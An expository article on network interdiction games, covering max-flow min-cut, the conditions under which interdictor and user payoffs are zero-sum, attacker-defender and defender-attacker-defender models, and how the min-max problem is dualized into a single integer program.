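# Network interdiction games: how they are formulated and solved, and why they are usually zero-sum

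## The players, the network and the order of moves

A network interdiction game is a mathematical model of a contest over a network, such as a road system, a railway or a set of smuggling routes. One player, the interdictor, uses a limited budget to remove or degrade parts of the network. The other player, the network user, then moves goods or people through what remains. In the most common version, the user tries to maximize the amount that gets through and the interdictor tries to minimize it. Operations researchers have worked on such problems since the 1950s, first to plan air strikes on railways and supply roads and later to catch drug smugglers. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) covers the subject from that founding work to recent models in which the players have incomplete information or move repeatedly.

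In the standard model each player moves once. The interdictor first picks the links to attack, and the user then sees all the damage and reroutes around it. Washburn (2006), in *Continuous Network Interdiction*, describes this as the usual order, and adds that in some models both sides move at once, neither knowing what the other has done. The interdictor has a limited budget, because otherwise it would attack everything. The budget can represent money, bombing sorties or inspection teams, and Washburn takes it to be whatever the interdictor can assemble between one shipment and the next.

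### Two drug routes

Cormican's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems* (1995), gives an example small enough to solve mentally. Cocaine travels from Colombia to Miami along two routes. Each leg of the route through Nicaragua can carry 10 kg a month, and each leg of the route through Jamaica and Nassau can carry 20 kg. If nobody interferes, 30 kg a month reaches Miami.

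Suppose the police can block only one leg. Blocking any of the three legs of the Jamaica route stops 20 kg, and the traffickers still deliver 10 kg through Nicaragua. Blocking the Nicaragua route instead would let 20 kg through, so the police should choose Jamaica.

If blocking the Nicaragua route costs 1 million dollars and blocking the Jamaica route costs 3 million, police with a budget of 2 million cannot afford to block Jamaica, the better target. They block Nicaragua instead, 20 kg a month still arrives, and the remaining million dollars goes unused.

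The best target can depend on what "can take 20 kg" means. Cormican suggests that the limit may be the most that traffickers can move along a leg without attracting police attention, or it may be physical, because only so many boats or crews are available for a sea crossing. The two readings could give quite different numbers for the same stretch of water.

### Flows and cuts

Routes with nothing in common are easy to compare one by one, but this stops working when routes cross and share links. The analysis then needs a few definitions.

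A network consists of nodes (such as ports, towns or road junctions) and arcs, which are one-way links between two nodes. Each arc has a capacity, the most flow it can carry in a given period. Flow starts at one node, the source, and ends at another, the sink. The flow into every other node must equal the flow out. The maximum flow is the most that the user can send from source to sink without exceeding any arc's capacity.

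Attacks on arcs are enough to model most practical cases. Cormican represents a two-way road as a pair of opposite arcs and lets one attack close both. He represents a junction that can be attacked as two nodes joined by an arc with the junction's capacity, so attacking the junction means attacking that arc. An arc that the interdictor may not attack, for political or tactical reasons, is assigned an infinite resource requirement.

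A cut is a division of the nodes into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other. Its capacity is the sum of the capacities of the arcs that cross from the source's side to the sink's side; arcs that cross backwards don't count. Everything that travels from source to sink has to cross between the two sides, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in the 1950s that the maximum flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut, which is known as the max-flow min-cut theorem.

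A small example network has a source s, a sink t and two other nodes, a and b. Its arcs and their capacities are s→a (7), s→b (1), a→b (3), a→t (3) and b→t (3). It has four cuts that separate s from t.

| Nodes on the source's side | Arcs that cross forwards | Capacity | Capacity without the largest arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s→a (7), s→b (1) | 8 | 1 |
| s and a | s→b (1), a→b (3), a→t (3) | 7 | 4 |
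| s and b | s→a (7), b→t (3) | 10 | 3 |
| s, a and b | a→t (3), b→t (3) | 6 | 3 |

The smallest cut has capacity 6. A flow of 6 units matches it: 5 units go from s to a and 1 from s to b, 2 of the 5 continue from a to b, and 3 units enter the sink from each of a and b. Because no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, a flow and a cut of equal size must be the largest flow and the smallest cut.

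An interdictor who can remove one arc does more damage by removing s→a than by removing either of the two arcs into t, which form the bottleneck. Removing s→a leaves a maximum flow of 1, while removing either bottleneck arc leaves 3, even though s→a has spare capacity in the undamaged network. The theorem also applies to the damaged network, so the interdictor is looking for the cut that will be smallest after the removals. The last column of the table ranks the cuts this way.

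The general problem looks like this in symbols. Let $y_{ij}=1$ if the interdictor removes the arc from node $i$ to node $j$, and $0$ otherwise. Let $r_{ij}$ be the cost of removing it, $R$ the budget, $u_{ij}$ the arc's capacity and $x_{ij}$ the flow on it. The problem is

$$\min_{y}\;\max_{x}\;\bigl(\text{flow from } s \text{ to } t\bigr)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum r_{ij}\,y_{ij}\le R,\qquad 0\le x_{ij}\le u_{ij}(1-y_{ij}),$$

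together with the rule that flow in equals flow out at every intermediate node. The factor $1-y_{ij}$ cuts the capacity of a removed arc to zero. The "min" stands outside the "max" because the interdictor moves first: for each affordable plan, work out the best flow the user could still achieve, then choose the plan for which that flow is smallest. With five arcs and one removal there are five plans to try (six with the option of doing nothing). The number of plans grows very fast with the size of the budget.

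### The game-theory terms

A game is zero-sum if, in every outcome, one player gains exactly what the other loses. In Cormican's example, each kilogram that reaches Miami is a gain to the traffickers and an equal loss to the police, so the flow alone determines both players' payoffs.

The user's best response to an interdiction plan is the choice that gives the user the highest payoff once that plan is in place. Here it is a maximum flow through the surviving arcs. In a zero-sum game, the user's best response is also the worst one for the interdictor, so the interdictor can plan against the worst case without separately modeling what the user wants.

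Commitment means that one player, the leader, fixes a strategy first, and the other, the follower, observes it before choosing. Bombing a bridge is a clear example, since the truck drivers can see that it is down before they choose a route. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

A pure strategy is a single fixed plan, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over plans. In *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Wollmer (1968) assumed that an infiltrator would learn the probability of meeting a patrol at each place but not where the patrol was that day. With two paths and a patrol that never misses, the infiltrator can avoid the patrol if it always guards the same path. If the patrol chooses its path by tossing a coin, the infiltrator meets it half the time.

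A linear program maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every such maximisation has a corresponding minimisation, called its dual, with the same optimal value if one exists. The maximum flow problem is a linear program whose dual amounts to finding a minimum cut, so the max-flow min-cut theorem is a special case of linear-programming duality.

### Why Cormican denied that it was a game

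Cormican writes in his thesis, "The approach here is not game-theoretic." Given these terms, that looks odd, because he had just written down the min-max problem above, in which one opponent maximises a quantity and the other minimises it.

His reason was that in game theory, as he understood it, each opponent decides using known probabilities of the other's actions. His model doesn't fit that description. The interdictor strikes "with impunity" because the user can't retaliate. The user doesn't need to guess what the interdictor did, because the damage is visible. The interdictor also gains nothing by randomising when the user moves only after seeing which arcs are gone. Each plan leaves the user with a definite best flow, and the average over several plans can't be smaller than the smallest of those flows.

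Cormican used "game" only for games with hidden moves and mixed strategies. This was reasonable given the earlier interdiction literature. Wollmer had called his 1968 patrol problem, in which the second player knows only the probabilities, a zero-sum two-person game. The wider definition that is now standard also covers a leader who commits and a follower who observes and responds. Under that definition, Cormican's model is a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the leader uses a pure strategy.

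The label soon changed, although the mathematics stayed the same. Three years after the thesis, Wood, Morton and Cormican published a journal article on the version with uncertain interdictions, and an abstracting service filed it under "game theory". In *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, Letchford and Vorobeychik cite that article as their example of network interdiction, which they say models "zero-sum encounters" between an interdictor and a smuggler.

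### From Soviet railways to the drug trade

Interdiction planning predates the name, and it helped start the study of maximum flows. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) describes a secret report that T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force in 1955 on the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Pentagon declassified it in 1999 at Schrijver's request. Ford and Fulkerson later wrote that Harris had posed the maximum flow problem to them after he and Ross had worked out a simplified model of railway traffic. Schrijver points out, however, that Harris and Ross wanted to find a minimum cut, a place to break the rail system.

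Their network had 44 nodes and 105 two-way links. They pushed as much traffic through it as they could and sent the surplus trains back from any node that clogged. This method does not guarantee a maximum flow, but it produced a flow of 163,000 tons and a cut of the same capacity, which they labelled "the bottleneck". Because the two were equal, the flow was a maximum and the cut a minimum.

Harris and Ross set no limit on the number of links the attacker could destroy. Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, allowed the attacker only one. If the enemy has plenty of trains, the attacker should destroy the link whose loss most reduces the number of trains the system can carry. If trains are scarce, the best target is the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes.

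*Removing Arcs from a Network* (Wollmer, 1964) appeared a year later and is usually treated as the beginning of the field. Wollmer presented the problem as a sensitivity analysis, with no enemy, in which the aim is to find the n arcs whose loss would reduce the maximum flow the most. His examples were roads closed for repairs or blocked by accidents. To solve the problem, he laid a second network over the first so that every cut of the original became a route through the new one, with the cut's capacity as the route's length. The task was then to find the shortest route when up to n of its arcs may count as having zero length. The method is elegant, but it works only for networks that can be drawn flat with no arcs crossing, and it assumes that every arc takes the same resources to remove.

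During the Vietnam War, researchers again included an enemy in the problem. Durbin (1966), in *An Interdiction Model of Highway Transportation*, described a RAND computer program that found the road link whose loss would reduce the flow most, removed it, recalculated and went on to the next, while returning earlier broken links to service once they were repaired. Removing links one at a time may miss the best set, because each of two parallel roads can look dispensable while the other is open. Mustin (1967), in *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network*, asked how to divide a limited number of sorties among targets, and McMasters and Mustin (1970), in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*, studied the same choice under a total budget. Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, framed the problem as that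 of a field commander who wants to minimise the war material reaching the enemy's battlefields.

Wollmer developed his 1968 patrol model because this approach failed against infiltrators and guerrillas. He wrote that they needed so few supplies that bombardment could never reduce a network's capacity below what they required, so the only remaining option was to stop them in person.

Cormican criticized nearly all of this work because each method suited only its own application. A second wave of research, prompted mostly by the campaign against drug smuggling, produced more general methods. Cormican credits Steinrauf in 1991 and Wood, one of his advisers at the Naval Postgraduate School, in 1993 with recasting the problem as an integer program, which places no restriction on the shape of the network.

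### Attackers and defenders

The change of application also reversed who attacks and who defends. The interdictor is the attacker when aircraft bomb a user's supply roads, but the defender when police block the routes smugglers use to break in. In a single report, Washburn covers both insurgents who plant roadside bombs against convoys and authorities who try to make it unprofitable to ship drugs or illegally cut logs.

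The min-max problem is the same whether an analyst is helping the attacker or the network's operator. Durbin recommended his program both to people choosing targets on a road network and to people deciding where to spend money on repairing and improving the roads.

The terms can still confuse readers of related research. In the security games that Letchford and Vorobeychik study, the defender always leads by committing to probabilities of guarding various targets, and an attacker who knows those probabilities then picks a target to hit. In an interdiction game, the leader is whoever removes the arcs, which may well be the attacker.

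## Testing whether the two sides' payoffs are opposite

The min-max problem has a single objective, the flow from source to sink, so an analyst can use it only if that number describes what both players want. The game is zero-sum if the interdictor's loss equals the user's gain in every possible outcome, where an outcome is an interdiction plan paired with a response by the user. Checking only the likely outcomes isn't enough, because the user compares all the possible responses before picking one, and the interdictor has to predict that choice.

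The two sides don't need to use the same units. Dahan and Amin (2016), in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, give the condition for a slightly wider class, the strictly competitive games, in which one payoff is a negative multiple of the other plus a constant:

$$u_{\text{user}}=-\lambda\,u_{\text{interdictor}}+\beta,\qquad \lambda>0.$$

Suppose traffickers earn a fixed sum per kilogram delivered and the police count a fixed amount of harm per kilogram. Their payoffs pass the test because rescaling one of them makes the game zero-sum. If the network carries two drugs and the more profitable one is less harmful, the payoffs fail because no single scaling factor $\lambda$ works for both drugs.

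The maximum-flow problem passes because both sides count the same flow. So does the shortest-path problem, which Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, treats as the standard case of interdiction. There the interdictor slows arcs down instead of removing them. If an arc normally takes time $c_{ij}$ and an attack adds a delay $d_{ij}$, the user's travel time is

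$$\sum (c_{ij}+d_{ij}\,y_{ij})\,x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}=1$ if the user's path includes the arc. The user wants this sum to be small and the interdictor wants it to be large. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, describe interdiction games in general this way, as two opponents who pull the same objective in opposite directions.

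However, a model can pass this test simply because the modeller has left out real costs, such as what smugglers pay for boats and crews and what police pay for patrols. Whether these omissions matter depends on who bears the cost and who moves first.

### Planning against an enemy whose aims are unknown

Planners often assume opposite payoffs out of caution, without believing that the enemy really has them. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, studied pipelines, borders and power grids from the side of the people who run or protect them. In their attacker-defender model, terrorists disable parts of a system and the operator then runs the rest as cheaply as possible. The terrorists are the interdictor, and the operator, whom the paper calls the defender, is the network user. If $y$ is the attack, $x$ the operator's decisions and $c$ the vector of operating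 costs and penalties for unmet demand, the problem is

$$\max_{y}\;\min_{x\in X(y)}\;c\,x,$$

where $X(y)$ contains whatever the operator can still do after the attack.

This formulation assumes that the terrorists understand the system perfectly and want to damage it as much as possible. Brown and colleagues call these assumptions "strong but prudent". Let $V$ be the operating cost after the worst attack that the terrorists have the resources to carry out. The assumptions are prudent because $V$ is the maximum over all such attacks, so terrorists who want publicity instead, or who misunderstand the system, can't push the cost above $V$.

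The bound also holds only if the operator responds as well as the model assumes and the analyst does not underestimate the terrorists' resources. Since nobody knows what those resources are, the paper recommends solving the model for a range of resource levels.

The figures from such a study of the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve don't depend on what the attackers want. The section has two storage sites, and destroying both cuts output to zero. If the operator protects a backbone of components that connects the sites to the rest of the system, attackers must destroy at least seven other components before maximum output falls below half. If the operator instead protects a ten-mile zone around each site, three-quarters of the capacity survives any number of attacks.

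The same reasoning works when the unknown enemy moves second. Near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues placed checkpoints, patrols and sensors to catch an infiltrator who sees them all and takes the route with the lowest chance of detection. The larger of two visible packages raised that chance to 11 percent, from 4 percent with no improvements. With a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the route that an unsuspecting infiltrator would choose, the chance rose to 60 percent. But Brown and colleagues point out that infiltrators would eventually catch on, so the 60 percent is not guaranteed. The 11 percent holds even against an infiltrator who knows everything, if the estimated detection probabilities are right. Brown and colleagues trust those estimates more for comparing plans than as absolute figures.

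### Protecting the network before the attack

An operator who knows the worst attack will want to prevent it. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures*, distinguish attacker-defender models, which measure how vulnerable a system is, from defender-attacker models, which plan defences against a known adversary. Combining them gives a three-level problem. The defender first protects some components, the attacker then hits others, and the defender finally runs what remains:

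$$\min_{w}\;\max_{y}\;\min_{x}\;c\,x,$$

where $w$ records which components are protected and therefore immune. All three levels share one objective, so the game is still zero-sum.

An operator deciding which lines to protect has to compare whole sets of lines, because protecting some leads attackers to target others. Brown and colleagues showed this on a standard model power grid with 69 lines, where attackers could cut four lines and the operator could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour in unmet demand. Protecting the four lines hit in that attack, plus the best four others, reduced the worst case to $538,192 an hour. The best set of eight reduced it to $421,028 an hour and included only two of the four original targets.

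Three-level problems are much harder than two-level ones. In a two-level problem, computing the damage from a proposed attack only requires solving the user's flow or path problem, which is easy. The two-level problem therefore belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. In a three-level problem, checking a proposed defence means finding the worst attack against it, which is itself a hard problem. The question "is there a defence such that every attack leaves enough flow?" belongs to the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains questions with one "there is" followed by one "for every".

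Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues proved that maximum-flow interdiction with protection is among the hardest problems in this class, even if every protection and every attack uses one unit of budget. They proved the same for shortest-path interdiction with protection and the defence of an electric grid, even if every protection uses one unit. If the complexity classes differ, as is usually assumed, no one can rewrite these problems as single-level programs of manageable size. Analysts have to break them into parts instead, as *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) does for a transportation network.

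### Delaying a weapons project

The network in an interdiction game can represent the tasks in a project rather than routes that carry something. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a country secretly building its first nuclear weapons. The project has about 200 tasks and some 600 rules about which tasks must come before others. The longest chain of dependent tasks determines when the project ends. An interdictor uses embargoes, sabotage or other means to delay a few tasks. The country, which the paper calls the proliferator, sees the delays and can respond by switching to another of three methods of enriching uranium or by spending money to speed tasks up.

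The interdictor's best target is not always on the longest chain of tasks. In one small example, attacking any task on that chain delays the project by two weeks. Attacking one task off the chain delays that task by six weeks, and since it has two weeks of slack, the project is delayed by four.

Both players care about a single number, the project's completion time. Without interdiction, the project takes 260 weeks. Two interdictions lengthen it to 356 weeks if the proliferator never notices them, and to 348 weeks if the proliferator sees them and replans. Secrecy therefore adds only eight weeks to the delay, and the paper concludes that the project has weaknesses that the proliferator can't plan around.

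They describe their estimate as conservative because a real interdictor could hold some effort back and use it later. But they also let the interdictor choose a separate set of targets for each enrichment method, assuming it will learn in time which method the proliferator has chosen. This assumption makes the estimate less conservative, since an interdictor without that intelligence would achieve less.

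In *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, Letchford and Vorobeychik find that the literature is mostly zero-sum and single out this model, but they observe that it keeps the minimax form. It does so because the proliferator has a budget but gets no credit for spending less. At full speed, enrichment by gas centrifuge takes about 196 weeks and costs 108 million dollars, while the aerodynamic method takes about 192 weeks and costs 258 million (the paper notes that its costs are fictitious). A proliferator who cared about money might well accept four more weeks to save 150 million dollars.

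The game would not be zero-sum with such a proliferator, but the calculated delay would still be a valid minimum. The model gives the earliest date anyone could finish under the chosen interdictions, and a thriftier proliferator finishes then or later. The interdictor might, however, have found a better plan by accounting for the thrift.

### What opposite payoffs make possible

The weapons study relies on a guarantee that every zero-sum model provides. Let $h(y,x)$ be the harm to the interdictor when it carries out plan $y$ and the user responds with $x$. The harm from plan $y$ can't exceed $\max_x h(y,x)$, whatever the user's motives. An interdictor who solves the min-max problem chooses the plan with the lowest maximum harm, and needs no information about the user's preferences.

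If the user's aims really are opposite to the interdictor's, the upper bound on harm to the interdictor is also the predicted harm. The same number measures the user's gain, and every optimal solution has that value. In a game with separate payoffs, two equilibria can leave the players with quite different results, so an analyst who has found only one does not yet know what payoffs to expect.

A user often has several maximum flows to choose from, but they all deliver the same amount and so harm the interdictor equally. The analyst therefore doesn't need to predict which one the user will pick.

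Finally, opposite payoffs often allow the analyst to merge the two levels. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) does this for a simpler weapons project, in which the proliferator has only one enrichment method. The interdictor maximises the completion time that the proliferator minimises. Linear-programming duality replaces the inner minimisation with a maximisation of equal value, so the two levels become a single maximisation. This works because the interdictor cares only about the value of the user's best response, which the dual problem gives. That value isn't enough if the harm depends on which response the user picks.

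Even when payoffs are opposite, the two levels can be merged only if the user's problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues show that the problem gets much harder when it isn't. If the proliferator has one method and can't speed tasks up, and every interdiction costs the same, a fast algorithm solves the problem. Allowing faster work at extra cost makes the problem NP-complete, though the levels still merge. If the proliferator can choose between methods, it is hard even to calculate how much delay a given interdiction plan would cause.

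### Costs that only one side bears

Suppose that both sides agree about the harm $h(y,x)$, which is also the user's gross gain, but that the interdictor pays $c(y)$ for its plan. The payoffs are then

$$u_{\text{interdictor}}=-h(y,x)-c(y),\qquad u_{\text{user}}=h(y,x).$$

They no longer sum to zero. But once the interdictor has fixed $y$, the cost $c(y)$ is the same for every response, so the user ranks the responses exactly as before and chooses the one with the largest $h$. The interdictor's problem becomes

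$$\min_y\;\Bigl[c(y)+\max_x h(y,x)\Bigr],$$

which is still a min-max problem with one objective. Adding $c(y)$ to the user's payoff would make the game exactly zero-sum without altering any choice the user makes. The cost may of course change the best plan, since an expensive attack may no longer be worth it. It doesn't change the method of finding that plan, and tied responses still do equal harm.

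A cost that falls only on the user is a different matter. Let the user pay $k(x)$, so that

$$u_{\text{interdictor}}=-h(y,x),\qquad u_{\text{user}}=h(y,x)-k(x).$$

The effect depends on the order of moves. If both sides move at once, the interdictor can't influence $x$. Adding $k(x)$ to its payoff then changes every plan's expected payoff by the same amount, whatever it believes about the user, so its ranking of plans stays the same. The payoffs become $-(h-k)$ and $h-k$, which are opposite. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, that are best responses to each other. Neither player's best responses have changed, so the equilibria are the same.

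Two games related in this way are strategically equivalent, which *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) defines to mean that each player's payoffs in the two games differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that player's own action. One can test for this equivalence by adding the two players' payoffs, after rescaling one if necessary. If the sum splits into a part that depends only on the interdictor's action and a part that depends only on the user's, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. For games small enough to write as a table, *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) gives an algorithm that makes this check and then finds an equilibrium with a single linear program.

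A fine that the user pays only when caught depends on both players' actions. In general, it can't be written as the sum of one term that depends only on the user's action and another that depends only on the interdictor's, so the game isn't equivalent to a zero-sum game even when both sides move at once.

Dahan and Amin applied the idea to flows. Their user sends a flow $x$ and pays a transport cost $T(x)$, while their interdictor attacks a set of arcs $y$ at a cost $C(y)$, and neither sees the other's choice. Each unit that arrives is worth $p_1$ to the user, and each unit lost is worth $p_2$ to the interdictor. If $F(x)$ is the amount sent and $F(x,y)$ the amount that arrives, the payoffs are

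$$u_{\text{user}}=p_1F(x,y)-T(x),\qquad u_{\text{interdictor}}=p_2\bigl(F(x)-F(x,y)\bigr)-C(y).$$

Divide the first by $p_1$ and add $C(y)/p_2$, which the user can't affect. Divide the second by $p_2$, then subtract $F(x)$ and add $T(x)/p_1$, neither of which the interdictor can affect. The results are

$$F(x,y)-\frac{T(x)}{p_1}+\frac{C(y)}{p_2}$$

and its exact negative. So a game with two different valuations and two separate costs has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

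In the case they study most closely, attacking an arc costs as much as its capacity, and some maximum flow uses only the cheapest paths. If a delivered unit is worth 6 to the user and costs 3 to transport, and a lost unit is worth 2 to the interdictor, then in one equilibrium the user sends a maximum flow with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends nothing. The interdictor attacks a whole minimum cut with probability 1/2 and otherwise does nothing. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) later removed the restriction to the cheapest paths and showed how to compute equilibria efficiently for general transport and attack costs.

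None of this carries over to an interdictor who moves first. The argument for simultaneous play treated $k(x)$ as something the interdictor couldn't influence. When the user sees the plan and responds to it, the interdictor does influence $x$, and through it $k(x)$. An analyst who adds $k(x)$ to the interdictor's payoff anyway ends up solving

$$\min_y\max_x\,\bigl[h(y,x)-k(x)\bigr],$$

which makes the user's profit as small as possible. The interdictor wanted to minimise harm, and the plan that hurts the user most may not be the one that protects the interdictor best.

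### Three routes

A small example shows how much this can matter. A smuggler takes one of three routes, and the police can block one. The routes differ in their cost to the smuggler and in the harm they lead to, which equals the smuggler's revenue.

| Route | Harm | Cost to the smuggler | Smuggler's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Police who use the zero-sum model expect the smuggler to take the most harmful open route, while those who know the smuggler's costs expect the smuggler to take the most profitable one.

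| Blocked route | Most harmful open route | Harm in the zero-sum model | Most profitable open route | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | 10 | B | 6 |
| A | B | 6 | B | 6 |
| B | A | 10 | C | 2 |
| C | A | 10 | B | 6 |

Police who follow the zero-sum model block A, and the smuggler takes B, causing a harm of 6. The harm would have been the same if they had blocked nothing, because the smuggler never wanted to use A. If the police instead anticipate the smuggler's profit, they block B. Route A is still open, but it earns the smuggler only 1, so the smuggler takes C and the harm is 2.

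The example also shows what commitment adds. Suppose the smuggler chooses a route without seeing the block, and if he runs into it, he still pays for the trip but delivers nothing. If both sides choose at once, the equivalent zero-sum game gives the equilibrium. The police block B with probability 5/8 and C with probability 3/8, the smuggler takes B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4, and the expected harm is 1.5.

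If the police announce their probabilities first, they can block B slightly more than 5/8 of the time and C correspondingly less, so that the smuggler always does best by choosing C. The expected harm then falls to just above $2\times 5/8=1.25$. In a zero-sum game, the announcement would not help them, because the best result a player can secure by committing to probabilities equals the equilibrium value.

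### When ties start to matter

If the smuggler's cost on route A falls from 9 to 8 and the police block B, the smuggler earns a profit of 2 on either A or C. The smuggler is indifferent between them, but the police suffer a harm of 10 on A and 2 on C. The police should block B if they assume the smuggler will break ties in their favor. If they assume the opposite, they should block A, which limits the harm to 6. The payoffs don't determine which assumption is right. Game theorists call the solution under the first assumption a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the solution under the second a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

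Exact ties may be rare in practice. Letchford and Vorobeychik solved interdiction problems with separate payoffs for the two sides under both assumptions about ties, and found a negligible difference. But whole-number data make ties common, and Yeh found that they caused a problem in one of his own models. In that model, the defender lengthens the attacker's shortest path and also has to supply some outposts by routes that avoid that path. The supply cost can differ between tied shortest paths. In one small instance, two attacker paths tied at length 10, and the supply cost was 7 or 9 depending on which path the software returned. Yeh fixed this by keeping the supply routes off every shortest path, so that the answer no longer depends on the choice between them.

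Mistaken estimates are a more common danger than exact ties. Suppose the police believe that route A costs the smuggler 9, when it really costs 7. They block B and expect a harm of 2. But the smuggler takes route A, which earns 3, over route C, which earns only 2, and the harm is 10. Had the police blocked A, the harm could not have exceeded 6, whatever the smuggler's costs were.

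## Writing the interdictor's problem as one integer program

Commercial solvers handle integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers, but they can't take a problem that contains a second player's optimisation. When the players' payoffs are opposite, duality turns the min-max problem into a single integer program. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) call this "dualize-and-combine" in *Network Interdiction Goes Neural*, and Smith and Song list dualisation among the most common ways of solving interdiction problems.

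This section's example has the same shape as the earlier five-arc network but different capacities: s→a (7), s→b (4), a→b (3), a→t (5) and b→t (5). The interdictor can remove one arc. Before any attack, the user can deliver 10 units. To do this, the user sends 6 to a and 4 to b, moves 1 from a to b, and sends 5 from each node to the sink.

### The min-max model

It helps to add an artificial arc from the sink back to the source, with no capacity limit. Flow in then equals flow out at every node, including s and t, and the flow $x_{ts}$ on the return arc is the total delivered. In the notation used earlier, the min-max model becomes

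$$\min_{y}\;\max_{x}\;x_{ts}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_{ij}\le u_{ij}(1-y_{ij}),\qquad \sum r_{ij}y_{ij}\le R,\qquad y_{ij}\in\{0,1\},$$

together with flow conservation at every node.

Simply minimising $x_{ts}$ subject to these constraints is a mistake, because the solver can then set the flows as well as the attacks, and it makes every flow zero. The mistake is easy to spot, since the answer is zero even when the budget is zero.

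### Replacing the flow with a cut

Suppose the interdictor has already chosen $y$. Give each node $i$ a number $\alpha_i$, with $\alpha_s=0$ and $\alpha_t=1$. If the user delivers $F$ units, then

$$F=\sum x_{ij}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i),$$

where the sum leaves out the return arc. This holds because each intermediate node's number appears once for every unit that enters and once, with the opposite sign, for every unit that leaves. Only the source and the sink remain, and they contribute $F(\alpha_t-\alpha_s)=F$.

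Now give each arc a number $\beta_{ij}\ge 0$ that is at least $\alpha_j-\alpha_i$. Since no arc carries more than its surviving capacity,

$$F\;\le\;\sum x_{ij}\beta_{ij}\;\le\;\sum u_{ij}(1-y_{ij})\beta_{ij}.$$

Every permitted choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore gives an upper limit on what the user can deliver. The dual problem looks for the lowest such limit:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\sum u_{ij}(1-y_{ij})\,\beta_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i-\alpha_j+\beta_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \alpha_s=0,\ \alpha_t=1,\ \beta_{ij}\ge 0.$$

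By duality, the lowest limit equals the maximum flow. At least one optimal solution uses only 0s and 1s, and such a solution describes a cut, with nodes where $\alpha_i=0$ on the source's side and nodes where $\alpha_i=1$ on the sink's side. An arc that crosses from the source's side to the sink's side needs $\beta_{ij}=1$, and for all other arcs $\beta_{ij}$ can be 0. In the undamaged example, the best choice is $\alpha_a=\alpha_b=0$, which puts both arcs into t across the cut and gives a limit of 5 + 5 = 10.

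### The step that needs opposite payoffs

The interdictor chooses $y$ to minimise the maximum flow, which is now written as a minimum over $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both levels are minimisations, so they combine into a single minimisation over $y$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

This step works only because the interdictor minimises the same number that the user maximises. *A Bilevel Network Interdiction Problem* (Lopes da Silva, Sharkey and Song, 2025) studies a case where the two numbers differ. The user is a human trafficker who maximises flow. Certain arcs represent victims, and the interdictor wants as few of these arcs as possible to carry flow. In the paper's small example, the maximum flow is 3 units. The trafficker can send all of it through one victim arc or spread it over all four, and the minimum cut is 3 either way.

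In such a case, the analyst has to keep the user's flow in the model and add a constraint that requires that flow to be optimal for the user. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026) write the general two-level problem this way in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*. They note that expressing this constraint through the dual introduces extra products of variables, which the analyst must then linearise.

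### Removing the product

The merged problem has a product too, because its objective multiplies $1-y_{ij}$ by $\beta_{ij}$. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, avoid it by rewriting the user's problem before taking the dual. Instead of setting a removed arc's capacity to zero, they leave the arc open and charge the user one unit for every unit that crosses it:

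$$\max_x\;x_{ts}-\sum y_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_{ij}\le u_{ij}$$

and flow conservation. A delivered unit is worth 1, so the user gains nothing by sending it over a removed arc. If the interdictor removes s→a in the example, the user can still push 10 units through, but 6 of them cross s→a and the net value is 4. Sending only the 4 units that go through b gives the same value.

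The attack now affects only the user's objective, so in the dual $y_{ij}$ appears by itself in a constraint. The result is the integer program that Steinrauf introduced in his 1991 thesis and Wood developed in *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993):

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta,y}\;\sum u_{ij}\beta_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i-\alpha_j+\beta_{ij}+y_{ij}\ge 0\ \text{ for every arc},\qquad \sum r_{ij}y_{ij}\le R,\qquad \alpha_s=0,\ \alpha_t=1,$$

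with every variable equal to 0 or 1.

| Variable | Meaning when it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| $y_{ij}$ | The interdictor removes the arc from $i$ to $j$ |
| $\alpha_i$ | Node $i$ is on the sink's side of the cut |
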